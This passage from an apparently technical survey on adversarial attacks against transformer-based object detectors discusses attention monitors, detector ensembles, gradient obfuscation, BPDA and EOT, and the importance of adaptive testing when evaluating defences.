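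The guarantees also require a lot of computation. Shrestha and colleagues note that DetectorGuard roughly doubles the running time on a single graphics processor, while NutNet adds about 8 per cent. ObjectSeeker's computation grows exponentially with the number of patches, which would make it impractical against attacks that scatter many small patches across the scene.

### Watching the attention itself

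A defender could also monitor the encoder for a token that receives far too much attention. With $N$ tokens and attention weights $a_{ij}$, the average share that token $j$ receives is

$$r_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_{ij}$$

These shares add up to 1, so the average is 0.001 in the example photograph with 1,000 tokens. If a patch captures every query in one head, its token's share in that head approaches 1, a thousand times the average. The monitor has to check each head separately because an average over heads could hide the peak.

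This alarm would miss an attack that disperses attention. If every token attends equally to all the others, each $r_j$ is exactly 0.001, and the image looks less suspicious than a clean one. A monitor could also measure how widely each token spreads its attention, using the entropy

$$H_i=-\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

which reaches its maximum of about 6.9 when attention is perfectly even. That might catch dispersion, although many background tokens may spread their attention widely in clean images too. But shuffling a row's weights doesn't change its entropy at all, so a successful permutation attack could evade both alarms.

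Deformable attention has no keys to monitor, so the defender would have to look for clusters of sampling points. This might reveal a patch that pulls the points towards it, but probably not one that pushes them off the objects.

An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can also stay below it. Suppose the alarm sounds when one token receives more than 5 per cent of a head's attention. The four tokens under a 64×64 patch could then take 20 per cent together without triggering it. A useful test would therefore set the threshold from clean images, allowing perhaps one false alarm per hundred images, and add a penalty to the attacker's objective for exceeding it. If the patch could still hide most objects, the alarm would offer little protection.

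The closest result in the benchmark is for Zmask, which checks for abnormally strong features inside a network. It was the least effective defence on the detection transformer. This is only a reason for caution, because features are not attention weights.

### Running a second detector

Nazeri and colleagues suggest running several different detectors together, because their attacks on DETR transferred only partly to Faster R-CNN. They did not test the idea.

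The benefit of using two detectors depends on how the system combines their outputs. If it accepts an object that either detector reports, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to add a false object. If it requires both detectors to agree, fooling one is enough to hide the pedestrian, while adding a false object requires fooling both. The system could instead treat strong disagreement as a warning, for example if DETR reports no objects and Faster R-CNN reports seven. It would then need a safe response, such as slowing down.

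If two detectors each miss 5 per cent of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only 0.25 per cent of the time. An attack makes the errors dependent because both detectors receive the same altered image. Even the partial transfer that Nazeri and colleagues measured weakens the second detector considerably.

An attacker with access to both models can also target them together. Nguyen and colleagues describe a joint objective for $M$ detectors:

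$$L_{\text{joint}}(x+\delta)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m L_m(x+\delta)$$

Here $L_m$ is the attack loss on detector $m$, and the positive weights $\alpha_m$ sum to 1. Attackers already use this objective to make perturbations transfer to unseen models. The attack could still be harder if fooling each detector required conflicting changes to the same pixels. To find out, a researcher would attack both detectors with full access and the usual budget, then count the objects that both missed. Testing only perturbations computed on DETR would greatly overstate the protection.

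### Blocked gradients and missing adaptive attacks

Many defences have looked strong because the attack couldn't compute a useful gradient. The rounding in JPEG has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD gets no useful gradient through it and may stop making progress even if a harmful perturbation exists. *Shield* (2018), which compresses each 8×8 block at a randomly chosen quality, described this lack of a useful gradient as an advantage.

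Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that defences often seem robust only because they block the gradients attacks use or make them unreliable. Of the nine defences they examined from a leading machine learning conference, seven relied on this effect. They broke six of these completely and the other partly.

One of their techniques, BPDA, runs the real filter on the image but replaces the filter's derivative with that of a smooth approximation. Since a filtered photograph looks much like the original, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing. Zhang, Dong and Heide used BPDA on ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier. The table compares the classifier's accuracy under BPDA and under ordinary PGD at 4/255.

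| Filter | Ordinary PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 21.7% | 0.1% |
| Total variation | 44.4% | 6.4% |
| Learned denoiser (HGD) | 50.1% | 0.0% |
| Raw-image defence | 66.2% | 38.9% |

The raw-image defence performs best, but it includes a processing stage that its designers made non-differentiable to hinder attackers. Its result of 38.9 per cent therefore depends partly on how well BPDA approximated that stage. The designers did not repeat the BPDA test on the detector, so the detector's mAP of 60.2 under PGD does not show how it would perform against an attacker who knows the filter.

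Defences that use randomness are harder to test because a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. The attacker has to average gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Using EOT can change which defence looks best. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), purification did better than adversarial training under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but worse under projected gradient descent (PGD) with EOT.

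A thorough test also takes a lot of computation. *ADBM* (2024) attacks diffusion purifiers with 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws per step, or 4,000 gradients per image. If each gradient took one second, a single image would take 67 minutes, and the 5,000 COCO validation images would take one processor about 230 days. This may be one reason tests on detectors often use weaker attacks. New defences also still block gradients deliberately. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes doing so as a way to increase robustness in white-box tests.

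The defences in this section faced very different levels of scrutiny:

| Defence | Adaptive test |
|---|---|
| JPEG, smoothing, raw-image defence | On classifiers only |
| Diffusion repair for YOLOv8 | None; the attacks ignored the repair |
| ODPure | Yes, with backdoor triggers |
| SAR | None; its "adaptive" patches only follow the object |
| PAD, NutNet, SAC, DIFFender, LGS, Zmask, Jedi | Yes, with patches on objects |
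| DetectorGuard, ObjectSeeker | Covered by the proof, within the stated patch limits |

In the benchmark's adaptive tests, attackers easily bypassed SAC, and they defeated LGS by making the patch smoother. PAD remained largely effective. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its complex segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain, and they attribute DIFFender's relative resilience to its randomness. Athalye and colleagues had found similar explanations unreliable. The case for Jedi and Zmask is stronger in principle, because a patch that suppresses the high entropy or strong features they detect is also a weaker attack.

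For attacks on attention, an adaptive test would keep the attacker's attention objective and also compute its gradient through the cleaning step. For JPEG, this mostly means adding BPDA to the existing attack on DETR. A filter that worked against ordinary PGD but failed this test would have blocked the gradient without protecting the attention.
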